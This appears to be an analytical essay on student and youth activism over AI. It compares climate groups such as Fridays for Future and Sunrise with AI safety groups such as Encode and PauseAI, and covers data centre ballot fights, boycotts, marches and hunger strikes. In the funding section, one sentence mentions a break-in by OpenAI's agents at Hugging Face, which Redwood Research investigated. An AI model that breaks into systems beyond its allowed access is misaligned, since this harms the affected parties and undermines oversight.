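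The Green New Deal resolution had no chance of passing either, but it gave activists something to ask candidates about. The same may be happening with AI. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI. But the coalition behind these ideas is harder to hold together than Sunrise's was. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes left-wing activists who regard talk of extinction as industry hype, and AI safety advocates who think complaints about data centres' water use are greatly exaggerated. The two sides have even backed opposing candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March, a super PAC run by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger endorsed by Sanders.

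Opponents of data centres have had the clearest electoral success. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Harwood, North Dakota, was the only exception, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). These votes measure opinion on AI infrastructure much more directly than any race between candidates. Residents had won many fights before any vote. In Howell Township, Michigan, over 100 people spoke at a planning meeting that ran past 2 a.m., and the developer later withdrew a billion-dollar project. Researchers at the news site Heatmap counted more than 25 cancellations after local opposition in 2025, about 40% of the contested projects.

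These campaigns did not need young people to organise them. An organiser in Howell described a crowd of goths and grandmothers with walkers. Residents objected mostly to the effects on water, electricity bills and the look of the countryside, and a company can meet those objections by building somewhere else. One developer abandoned a site in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar project a hundred miles away. A ballot measure can therefore change where companies train AI models without changing what they train, unless opponents win in so many places that computing power becomes scarce.

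### University contracts and the ChatGPT boycott

Opposition to university contracts with AI companies is the nearest thing to divestment on today's campuses. California State University signed a $17 million deal with OpenAI in January 2025. *A dirty secret in disguise*, DeHoyos's column for a student newspaper, attacked the deal because the faculty had not agreed to it. The system's present contract is worth $39 million over three years. On 20 October 2026, the day of the national walkout, students at San Diego State University demanded that the system cancel it. *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026) reports that their signs raised a wide range of complaints about AI. A month later, the University of California agreed to pay $1.2 million to give ChatGPT to all its students and faculty. Members of the faculty had called the deal unwise, according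 to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026).

No university seems to have cancelled such a contract under student pressure yet. The California State contract brings OpenAI about $13 million a year, roughly a thousandth of its 2025 revenue, so here too any effect would have to come from stigma. Students may also find this campaign harder than divestment, because cancelling the contract would take away a tool that most young Americans have used, while selling a university's oil shares took nothing away from other students.

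QuitGPT started after Brockman and his wife gave millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. It asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions until OpenAI's executives stop funding Trump and the industry's super PACs, and the company refuses to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026) reports QuitGPT's claim that four million people have taken action. That total includes shares on social media, so it isn't a count of cancellations.

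The organisers make bolder claims in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a nonprofit for tech whistleblowers. They say that people uninstalled ChatGPT almost 600% more often after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and that their campaign directly caused 200,000 cancellations and cut the company's market value by $1.5 billion. Psst.org says it has not verified these figures. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions are worth $48 million a year, less than half a percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange, so the $1.5 billion cannot be a fall in market price. The organisers may have multiplied the lost revenue by about 30, a common way to value a fast-growing company. The Pentagon deal was widely reported that week, and the campaign was one of many reasons to uninstall the app.

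Brockman met part of QuitGPT's demand about super PACs when he backed out of Leading the Future, but OpenAI's staff influenced that decision more directly. The boycott has given students something to organise around, and it has supporters at Harvard, Stanford and several other universities. One activist at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures against a contract worth more than a million dollars a year. High school pupils from a conservative town in Minnesota are trying to start clubs across the state.

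The demands have little to do with loss of control over AI. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to a rival chatbot pays another company that is racing to build more powerful systems, and the organisers say they are not against AI. In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called for a boycott of all generative AI in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), arguing that the leading companies were imposing irreversible dangers on the public without its consent. That boycott would fit the concerns of student AI safety groups better, but people would have to give up far more than they do by switching apps.

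## Case studies of organisations: how the groups were built, and why some shrank or split

Boycotts and lawsuits need people who will still be working on them a year later, which is hard for student groups because their members graduate. The climate groups and the newer AI groups have tried several ways to deal with this. Most of what is known about how the groups worked internally comes from insiders' accounts, which are better evidence of how a group was organised than of who was right in its disputes.

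### Fridays for Future: open to anyone

Anyone could start a local FFF group without a fee or an application, and the groups usually had no legal body behind them. In Germany the local groups sent delegates to regular national telephone conferences, while working groups dealt with the press, the website and the demands. A pupil who had seen a strike on television could open a group chat, register a demonstration with the city and belong to the movement within a week. This suited people who came with their friends, as 87% of the pupils surveyed in March 2019 did, and it cost almost nothing. A local group without staff or an office can also do very little for a year and then start again, and Siebler and colleagues think this structure helped the movement survive the pandemic.

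FFF had no elected leaders, but some activists became famous because reporters needed somebody to quote. The best known were young women, whom Siebler and colleagues describe as underrepresented in parties and activism, so the attention was valuable. But the press, not the strikers, had chosen them. In January 2020 Joe Kaeser, head of the engineering company Siemens, offered Luisa Neubauer a seat on a supervisory board while activists were attacking the company's work for an Australian coal mine. She declined. Kaeser had chosen whom to deal with, and the movement had no procedure for deciding who should speak for it.

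Any local group could also embarrass the rest. In March 2022 the Hanover group withdrew a white singer's invitation to perform because she wore dreadlocks, which it considered cultural appropriation, and organisers across Germany had to answer for it. In Auckland, New Zealand, the school strike organisers dissolved their group in 2021, calling it a racist, white-dominated space.

The worst rupture came after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel went to war in Gaza. Greta Thunberg posted a picture of herself with a sign supporting Gaza, and the German branch said she was not speaking for it. Days later, FFF's international Instagram account accused Western media of brainwashing people into siding with Israel. The German branch disowned that post too, saying nobody had cleared it with them. Neubauer said publicly that she was disappointed Thunberg had not said more about the Jewish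 victims. In November, Thunberg invited a Palestinian and an Afghan speaker on stage at a climate march in Amsterdam. A man seized the microphone and said he had come for a climate demonstration.

German politicians treat Israel's security as a duty that follows from the Holocaust, while many activists elsewhere saw the war in Gaza as a colonial one. No structure would have removed that disagreement, but the movement's structure made it harder to contain. A few people controlled the international account, which seemed to speak for every national group, and those groups had no assembly that could vote on its posts. The German branch had already distanced itself from the account's posts about Israel in 2021, but two years later there was still no way to settle the dispute.

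### Sunrise: a strategy written in advance

Sunrise's founders thought about structure before they had any members. According to the encyclopedia article *Sunrise Movement*, three people used a $30,000 grant and a free office in 2013 to draft a climate plan, and Sara Blazevic and Varshini Prakash started the movement in 2015. They trained at Momentum, an organisation that teaches organisers to write a movement's story, strategy and rules before it launches. Volunteers learn these in intensive training and can then act without asking headquarters. Under one of Sunrise's principles, any three people could take action in its name. They were supposed to ask each other for advice but did not need permission.

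This allowed Sunrise to grow fast. After the sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's office in November 2018, thousands of young people wanted to join, and the group could send them a ready-made strategy, songs and instructions instead of staff. Within about two years it had several hundred local groups, called hubs. Fortune's *Sara Blazevic and Varshini Prakash* gives Blazevic's title as training director, a sign of how much depended on teaching newcomers the same plan. It notes that Sunrise set no age range, so anyone who felt young could join.

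Sunrise ran into trouble after Joe Biden won the 2020 election. Its plan had been built around making climate a central issue in that election, so the hubs needed a new one. Only the national staff, which had grown as donations came in, could write it. Hubs could choose their own protests but had no vote on the national strategy, the budget or the leadership. Sunrise's methods were good at absorbing recruits but gave them little say once they had joined. William Lawrence, one of the founders, made a similar criticism in essays for the magazine Convergence in 2022.

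Race made the question of power more painful. Some Black staff and volunteers said publicly that white, college-educated people made the decisions and used members of colour to make Sunrise look diverse. This can easily happen without anyone intending it when friends from good universities found a group and then hire people they know. Local autonomy caused a separate crisis in October 2021, when the Washington hub announced that it was pulling out of a voting rights rally because three Jewish organisations that supported Israel were taking part. National leaders criticised the statement and said the hub had not asked them to approve it, though Sunrise's principles did not require it to.

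Prakash stepped down as Sunrise's executive director in 2023. Under the new director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, Sunrise turned to high schools, where pupils asked their school boards for solar panels, electric buses and climate lessons. This gave new members a target they could reach before they left school. But in October 2025, Sunrise announced that it would widen its work beyond climate to resist what it called Donald Trump's "authoritarian assault" (Bravender, 2025, *Climate group broadens its scope*).

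### Why the climate groups shrank

The pandemic hurt a school movement more than it would have hurt an adult one, because school and university groups lose members every year as they graduate and must recruit to replace them. Suppose a university group has 40 members, ten in each of four years. Every summer the ten oldest graduate, and a third of the others lose interest. That leaves 20, so the group has to recruit 20 people each autumn to stay the same size. If it can't recruit for two autumns, it falls to about nine members, all in their last two years of study. In schools, a 16-year-old who led a strike in 2019 was 18 by the time large protests resumed, and younger pupils had not had the chance to learn from the older ones.

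FFF tried online demonstrations, bicycle protests and art campaigns, but none worked as well as the strikes had. American climate groups organised over Zoom and, according to Waging Nonviolence, later regained some of their ability to draw crowds. In September 2023, 75,000 people marched in New York. Early the next year, Sunrise and other groups planned mass civil disobedience in Washington against a gas export terminal in Louisiana, but called it off when the Biden administration paused its reviews of such projects. Engelfried credits the threat of the protest for the pause, though the administration also had an upcoming election and a reason to please young voters.

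Burnout is harder to measure. Chen and Gorski interviewed 22 American human rights and social justice activists who had burned out. The activists described a culture of selflessness in which admitting exhaustion felt like betraying the cause, and many blamed the way activists treated one another as much as the work. Teenagers who organise a weekly strike alongside exams are clearly at risk of burnout too. But interviews with people who burned out can't show how common it was, and someone who lost interest may find it more comfortable to say they burned out.

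People blame the groups' decline on their wider agendas more than the timing supports. Turnout at FFF's global strikes had fallen by more than four-fifths by September 2022, a year before the split over Gaza, and Sunrise was past its peak long before it turned its attention to Trump's wider programme. Groups often look for new subjects because the old one no longer draws a crowd. FFF's 2023 alliance with German public transport workers was one such attempt, and Siebler and colleagues thought it might win back a wider audience. Widening the agenda could still have slowed any recovery, since each added subject gives some supporters a reason to leave.

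Repression severely damaged the movement in some countries. Indian police arrested Disha Ravi, a 22-year-old co-founder of FFF's Indian branch, in February 2021 over an online guide to supporting farmers' protests. Russia jailed Arshak Makichyan, Moscow's best-known school striker, for six days in 2019 and later stripped him of his citizenship. In Germany and Britain, police raids and long prison sentences mostly affected groups that blocked roads. FFF's German strikes were legal and still shrank, so repression can't explain much of the decline there.

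### Encode: from school volunteers to a lobbying group

The oldest youth group in AI politics grew out of a campaign against a California ballot measure. Sneha Revanur was 15 when she launched Encode Justice, as it was then called, in July 2020. She had read an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into an algorithm that courts used to predict who would offend again. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were about twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. The ballot measure, Proposition 25, would have replaced cash bail with similar tools across the state. Revanur and 20 or 30 other pupils campaigned against it by telephoning voters and producing information material, and the measure lost by 13 points.

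Encode's volunteers cannot claim much credit for the measure's defeat. The bail bond industry, which the measure threatened with ruin, spent millions of dollars against it, and the margin was about two million votes. It was still an ideal first campaign for the organisation, with a fixed date, one demand and a win at the end. The group kept gaining volunteers, and had about 900 by the time of an interview reproduced by Encode. Revanur attributed much of this growth to luck, since public interest in AI surged just as the group was looking for members.

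State chapters gave school pupils practical projects. *Meet the Students Resisting the Dark Side of AI* (Mollenkamp, 2025) describes Deeksha Vaidyanathan, who led the California chapter until leaving high school. She spent six months working with a school district's technology chief, surveying students and teachers and writing a policy on AI in class, which the district adopted. The Texas chapter lobbied on sexual deepfakes of real people. These projects fit into a pupil's last two years at school, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk, which the national organisation was taking up in the same period.

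In 2024 Encode and two other organisations co-sponsored California's Senate Bill 1047, which means they helped to shape the bill and lobbied for it. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take reasonable safeguards, and would have made developers liable if they failed to do so and a disaster followed. On average, two-thirds of each chamber voted for it. Google, Meta, OpenAI, AI investors and eight Democratic members of Congress from California opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could also be dangerous. In a poll by a firm that favoured the bill but let an opponent help write the questions, 62% of Californians supported it.

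Encode also co-sponsored SB 1047's successor, Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Encode also lobbied for New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December after the governor negotiated it down to something close to the Californian model. Neither law contains the core of SB 1047, a broad duty to prevent catastrophe, backed by liability.

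These laws are the clearest legislative results any youth-founded AI group can claim, but Encode's share in them is uncertain. Scott Wiener, an experienced state senator, wrote both Californian bills. SB 53 built on the work of an expert panel that Newsom appointed after the veto, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Without Encode, Wiener would probably have found another sponsor. Unlike the others, though, a youth organisation could offer speakers whom nobody could accuse of wanting to protect a business.

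By 2026, Encode described itself as "a small advocacy team" that works on laws and coalitions. Lawmakers negotiate over months and want to deal with the same competent person each time, which a changing group of teenagers can't offer. Becoming a small team also made Encode easier to attack, though unlike a school chapter it had a lawyer to respond. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, revealed that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home, demanding private messages with lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI was then in a legal fight with Elon Musk and suspected that he was behind some of its critics. Encode has denied taking Musk's money.

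### Campus research groups

Unlike Encode, most student AI safety groups mainly run an introductory fellowship, a reading course of about eight weeks. Half a dozen students meet weekly with an older student who has taken the course. They discuss papers on how training can give an AI system the wrong aims, how to test for deception, and how governments might regulate AI. Some then join a technical project or apply to a research programme that pairs them with a professional. Groups at Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Cambridge follow versions of this pattern.

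Groups built this way cope well with graduation. The reading list stays when the organisers leave, and last year's participants can lead this year's course. Graduating into the field is also part of the purpose. Xander Davies, who helped to found Harvard's group as an undergraduate, went on to test the safeguards of AI models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. An organisation that counts former members working in the field regards such a move as a success, whereas an FFF group lost a striker when a member graduated.

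The groups' own effect is less clear, because students who sign up for eight weeks of technical reading are already interested, and many would have found the field anyway. When a group has more good applicants than places, it could learn more by choosing among them at random, then comparing the careers of those it admitted with those it turned away.

These groups run few public campaigns. Researchers who want to be taken seriously tend to avoid slogans, and many members hope to work for the companies that a campaign would criticise. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, argues that working for those companies is wrong. If she is right, some campus groups are training people for jobs they should not take. The groups' defenders reply that a company with a safety team is better than one with nobody competent to look for dangers, and that governments need the same expertise.

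The main funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its grants have paid student organisers and the organisations that advise them. Student groups can therefore offer free dinners, books and sometimes stipends without asking their members for anything, and they have less need to build support beyond the students who want to attend.

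### Humans in Control and Irreplaceable

Two newer organisations have hired people who learned to campaign in the climate movement. Bill McKibben, a writer and teacher at Middlebury College in Vermont, founded 350.org in 2008 with a few of the college's students. Two of those students, Jon Warnow and Phil Aroneanu, now run AI campaigns.

Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 and handed it to Warnow on 10 August, on the grounds that Warnow was better suited to running a grassroots organisation for several years. The organisation uses the snowflake model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams. If five staff each supported eight leaders, and each leader had a team of eight, the organisation would have 40 leaders and 320 other volunteers. If a quarter of the leaders graduated or moved away each year, the staff would have to train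 ten replacements, which five people can manage. The model fails if leaders only pass on instructions, because then the staff have to answer every question.

Humans in Control plans to form teams in states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries. Volunteers would go to events and ask candidates of both parties what they would do about AI. The immediate aim is a president who takes serious executive action in early 2029, and the long-term aim is an international agreement that stops anyone from building superintelligent AI without strong evidence that it can be controlled. The group thinks people's willingness to volunteer matters less than whether they stay, take responsibility and build teams that continue without close supervision, and it considers it too early to tell whether they will. It wants a student programme, but it also recruits parents and people in smaller towns, whose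 involvement won't be cut short by graduation.

Under *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable would recruit supporters in 2026, unite unions, parents, churches and climate groups behind a shared agenda in 2027, press every candidate in 2028, push a law through a new Congress in 2029, and have binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. It demands "a say" in how AI is used, "a stake" in the economy it creates, and "a slowdown" of systems that pose existential risks. Only the slowdown directly concerns loss of control, so Irreplaceable could win much of its programme while companies keep building those systems.

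Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026) describes the two decades that Irreplaceable's executive director, Aroneanu, spent on climate and democracy campaigns, including jobs at the American Civil Liberties Union and Climate United. Irreplaceable's partners for the October walkout reflect those connections. They included Sunrise, Climate Defenders, Food & Water Watch, National Nurses United, the Women's March and Humans in Control. A new group can reach many people quickly through other groups' members, but those members remain loyal to their original organisations.

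Irreplaceable's funding has attracted suspicion. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* (Wise, 2026) reported that the group was offering $2,000 a week for campaign work and employed a strategist who also worked for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. The centre has donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The article is hostile in tone and comes from an outlet that mainly covers cryptocurrency. A shared employee doesn't show who pays for Irreplaceable, and paid organisers are normal in American campaigns. But a group that presents itself as ordinary people against rich executives should expect questions about its funding, and publishing a list of its large donors would be a good way to answer them.

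### PauseAI breaks with PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as a network of local organisations under an international coordinating group. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on animal welfare, founded and leads it. The two organisations shared a central demand, but neither controlled the other.

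They differed over how to treat people who work at AI companies. Elmore publicly condemned individuals, including safety researchers, and called for Nuremberg-style trials of AI developers. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* defended the opposite approach and rejected personal attacks. Around the start of September 2026, the international group told supporters that it no longer endorsed PauseAI US's leadership. It regarded attacks on people's character as incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence.

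Elmore argues that this is an emergency, that polite criticism is easy to ignore, and that an angry confrontation can be the first thing that makes someone reconsider. Naming people also brings in donations and recruits. Others who disliked Elmore's style still thought PauseAI had drawn the line in the wrong place. They argued that voters judge character all the time, and that a movement has to be able to point out that an executive has broken promises. The better argument for PauseAI is the practical one that safety researchers inside the companies could give campaigners evidence and credibility, but few will do so for people who want to put them on trial.

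Because the two groups shared a name, a difference of style became a crisis. Some people in Britain had hesitated to join PauseAI there because they assumed it approved of Elmore's methods. The radical flank effect depends on the public seeing two separate groups, which is very hard when they are called PauseAI and PauseAI US. If they had used separate names from the start, each could have pursued its own method with less harm to the other.

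PauseAI US does more than promote one person's opinions. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a favourable account of its conference, describes training in lobbying and local presentations, followed by meetings with politicians and a protest. The writer found the group's strategy more reasonable than expected. Local organisers at the conference shared methods such as running festival stalls and repeatedly visiting the same representative's office.

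Before the break, da Rui and Fournes explained in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* why PauseAI cared so much about its image. The movement strategist Bill Moyer thought successful movements need ordinary citizens, organisers, reformers inside institutions and rebels, and da Rui and Fournes place PauseAI among the organisers. By their account, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but wanted to see more public support. Organisers supply that by showing politicians a large body of respectable voters, which is difficult if the group is also known for denunciations.

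Members also differ in their priorities. A PauseAI volunteer who commented on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other harms of AI. The volunteer's group accepts them and keeps its message to politicians on extinction. That is a sensible compromise for a small group, but it may not last as the group grows if these members begin to ask for a vote.

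### Forms that survive graduation

| Group | Who decides | What remains when students leave |
|---|---|---|
| Fridays for Future | Local groups, with no authority over the whole | A name and a tradition of strike dates |
| Sunrise | National staff, with hubs choosing their own protests | Staff and training material |
| Encode | A small professional team | Staff and their contacts with lawmakers |
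| Campus research groups | Student organisers | A reading list and graduates in the field |
| Humans in Control | Staff, with leaders running their own teams | Staff and volunteers who are not students |

An open network is the quickest to build and probably the best way to fill the streets on a single day, but it does badly at work that takes longer than a student's time in the group. Harvard's divestment campaign lasted nearly a decade, more than two generations of undergraduates, and it had older alumni and outside organisations to pass on knowledge as students left. Phoebe Barr, who worked on it, later joined a sit-in against fossil fuel money in research. Engelfried notes that the campus energy campaigns of the 2000s had small direct effects but deliberately trained a generation of organisers. Warnow and Aroneanu kept organising after Middlebury because they had created an organisation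 that could employ them.

For a student AI safety group, this suggests dividing the work. Students can run anything that fits into a year, such as a course, a petition against a contract or a set of visits to a legislator. People who stay involved for longer, such as paid staff or alumni who give a few hours a month, should keep the records, train new leaders each autumn and maintain relations with politicians. A new leader should take over while the old one is still on campus, because the most useful knowledge, such as which official answers emails, is rarely written down.

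The groups also need rules about using their name before a dispute arises. FFF's German branch, Sunrise's national office and PauseAI all had to disown people who spoke under a name they shared. It would have helped to agree in advance who may post from the common account, which subjects need a vote and how a local group can lose the name. Members should also have some say over national strategy, or the staff, who stay longer, will end up deciding everything. Encode avoided the problem by shrinking to a professional team. That works for lobbying, but without hundreds of young members, the team will find it harder to claim to speak for a generation.

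### Dependence on a few donors

Da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI had spent under $600,000 since 2023, or about $200,000 a year, across more than 15 countries. Two of Irreplaceable's $2,000-a-week posts would cost slightly more per year. PauseAI's largest single funder has been the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The money was due to run out in October 2026, and PauseAI's British group had no funding guaranteed after June, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

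AI safety research groups have much more money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, 60 times everything PauseAI had spent. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that underfunded groups develop a "scarcity mindset" and hold back when they could act boldly. Gates founded one of the groups that would benefit from more funding, but the gap is too large to dismiss the argument as self-interested.

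Dependence on funders also affects what a group can say. PauseAI broke with its American namesake within weeks of when its own money was due to run out, and some people close to the dispute believe that large funders disliked PauseAI US. The timing doesn't prove that money was the motive, since PauseAI had long disagreed with Elmore's approach. But a group with one main funder can't easily show that it acted on principle alone, and it may have to close if that funder withdraws. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, closed in 2025 after its usual donors declined to continue. Climate groups have the same weakness, and 350.org suspended its work in the United States late that year when its income fell.

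AI safety groups have the added difficulty that some of their money comes from the industry they want to restrain. Stan reports that the next wave of funding, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies listing on the stock market. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A donor whose wealth is in AI shares can sincerely want safer AI, but a freeze on development would reduce the value of the donation. Humans in Control accepts money from employees of frontier AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. That rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although an engineer with a large shareholding has much the same financial interest as an executive.

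Small regular donations would reduce this dependence. If 3,000 supporters each gave $5 a month, they would raise $180,000 a year, nearly what PauseAI spent in an average year, and the organisation could survive losing any one of them. Students can rarely afford even that, but graduates can, so a campus group that keeps its former members' contact details gains potential donors every summer.

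## The record of AI protests so far

With budgets this small, AI campaigners could hardly have drawn large crowds, and their biggest marches on AI companies have attracted a few hundred people each. Most of these figures come from organisers or reporters' estimates. No research team seems to have surveyed the marchers, as social scientists did at the school strikes, so nobody knows how many were students.

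### Marches on company offices

On Saturday 28 February 2026, marchers walked from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI's press release (2026) put the crowd at more than 300 and called the march the largest protest yet to focus on AI. A volunteer who took part wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026). The lower figure is more believable because it came from the organisers, who had every reason to overestimate.

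The marchers wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in developing advanced AI, as a first step towards binding international rules. According to PauseAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already backed a pause in principle. PauseAI's British group organised the march with partners including Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harm that existing AI products do, and a youth group called Mad Youth Organise. The volunteer said young people did much of the organising.

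People marched for different reasons. The volunteer heard about data centres' use of energy and water, about teachers and programmers who feared for their work, and about "a loss of control". The volunteer used that phrase to mean that AI systems were arriving in schools and offices before anyone had asked the public, which is not what safety researchers mean by it. When a passer-by asked what the marchers feared most, the volunteer thought first of warfare and surveillance but talked about data centres because they were easier to explain.

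The San Francisco march in March 2026 had a narrower aim. Nearly 200 people marched from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI under the banner "Stop the AI Race" (Dada, 2026, *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*). They asked each company to commit to stop work on its most advanced systems if all the other leading developers did the same. A company could promise that without giving its rivals any advantage, but none of the three responded publicly. The crowd included academics and former employees of AI companies. Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, told reporters that AI able to improve itself could lead to human extinction. Futurism quotes Trazzi as calling the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

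In July, protesters met outside OpenAI's headquarters and marched to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) puts their number in the "hundreds", which may be more than in March or about the same. Other protests at company offices have had different aims. Early in the year, a small crowd gathered outside OpenAI to object to military AI and mass surveillance, as Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes.

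### Students in lobbies and on campuses

Students played a larger part from August. On 10 August, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office. They unrolled a banner that read "Stop Stealing Our Future" and stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT, the group behind the ChatGPT boycott, organised the occupation. According to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026), the two groups described it as one of many actions that month, across more than 20 states, meant to make politicians "Dump Big Tech".

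Sunrise had used the same tactic in Nancy Pelosi's office in 2018, where protesters asked for one thing she could have granted. This time the student organiser Raya Gupta spoke about jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections bought by technology companies. OpenAI could stop spending money on politics, but it could not resolve the other concerns by itself.

Four days later, demonstrators in hot pink "AI agent" vests walked into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, with balloons and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". Bishop (2026) reports in *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* that they belonged to a national campaign against the expansion of AI. The protest was a joke about loss of control, and it won national attention without blocking anyone.

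The National Walkout to Freeze AI, on 20 October, was the most widespread protest. Irreplaceable had launched only that August, yet rallies took place in 50 American cities and on campuses, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The crowds reporters described were small. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco office with signs such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers". News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students walked out at the State University of New York's Purchase campus, and others at Fordham University. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026), published two days before the protest, reported that organisers expected students from seven universities, including MIT and Harvard, to gather outside the State House for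 two hours.

The New York students who spoke to News 12 Westchester worried mostly about everyday harms. A final-year mathematics and computer science student feared that AI would take the entry-level coding jobs that graduates usually start in. Another said that people could no longer write a basic essay without it. A first-year student at Fordham called AI dangerous and unregulated, which could refer to everyday or catastrophic harms. A television reporter chose these three, so they may not be typical, but their answers fit the polls, in which young Americans worry more about work and learning than about superintelligence.

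A week later, on 27 October, students in New Mexico walked out over data centres. More than 100 people marched through Albuquerque to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. Pupils from an arts school marched to the state capitol in Santa Fe, and others rallied in Las Cruces. A climate group, Youth United for Climate Crisis Action, led the walkouts. It opposes Project Jupiter, a very large data centre under construction in the south of the state, and a bill of Heinrich's that would speed up permits for power lines, pipelines and solar farms. The weekend before, the group had gathered more than 100 people from 20 organisations to plan a campaign for a statewide ban on data centres.

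*Power down* (Hendricks, 2026) quotes a detailed defence of the bill from Heinrich's office. The bill would make data centres that draw 20 megawatts or more pay their own transmission costs, which the office argued would lower families' electricity bills. The office gave this response before the marchers arrived, so the march didn't cause it, though the campaign may have. The response was much more than the companies gave the marchers in San Francisco. Heinrich answers to voters in New Mexico, and the protesters had named a bill that he could change or withdraw.

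### Hunger strikes

The hunger strikes have involved the fewest people and have been entirely about catastrophic risk. Guido Reichstadter began his outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 1 September 2025, taking vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. He gave the company a letter asking its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing the most advanced AI. Reichstadter was one of three men fasting that month, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). Trazzi, who later organised the San Francisco march, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office and stopped well before Reichstadter, who lasted 30 days. Several national news sites covered the fasts, but neither company responded, according to UnHerd (2026).

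In November 2026 Anthropic told investors, in its stock market listing documents, that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On the 19th, the day the company went public, police arrested protesters at its headquarters (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Four days later, Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike there to demand that Anthropic stop work on recursive self-improvement. Sky Parker joined for a planned four days, and on Thanksgiving several supporters sat with Callender at a table laid with empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately reply to questions from Davis (2026), who described the protest in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*. Callender's hunger strike reached its tenth day on 2 December.

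TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end Callender's fast. Anthropic could halt all AI research and training and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Governments could ratify a treaty that halts AI development, or the federal or Californian government could use executive powers to stop self-improvement work. The other four are a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than three days, a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, a better use for Callender's time, and failing health.

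The eighth is a warning on every Anthropic product, headed "AI might kill everyone". Anthropic could agree to it quickly, and had already warned investors in its prospectus that AI could end humanity. It would therefore be awkward for the company to explain why it does not tell its customers the same thing. The warning would still hurt Anthropic commercially, especially if its rivals did not carry one. Callender plans to take the demand to OpenAI next.

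Callender spoke of going without food for 40 days or more. The Irish republican prisoners who starved themselves to death in 1981 lived between 46 and 73 days, so 40 days is close to the point where fasting kills. A hunger strike puts pressure on its target only if the target or the public cares what happens to the striker. Sunrise's hunger strikers did not sway Senator Manchin in 2021, and a company may be even harder to sway because it has no voters. Many people who share Callender's fear are unwilling to go so far. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

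### Which worries brought out more people

| Date | Place | People | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2026 | London | More than 300 | A pause, and the harm AI already does |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Extinction |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | Hundreds | The work of three AI companies |
| 10 August 2026 | Washington | More than 30 | Jobs, water, money in politics |
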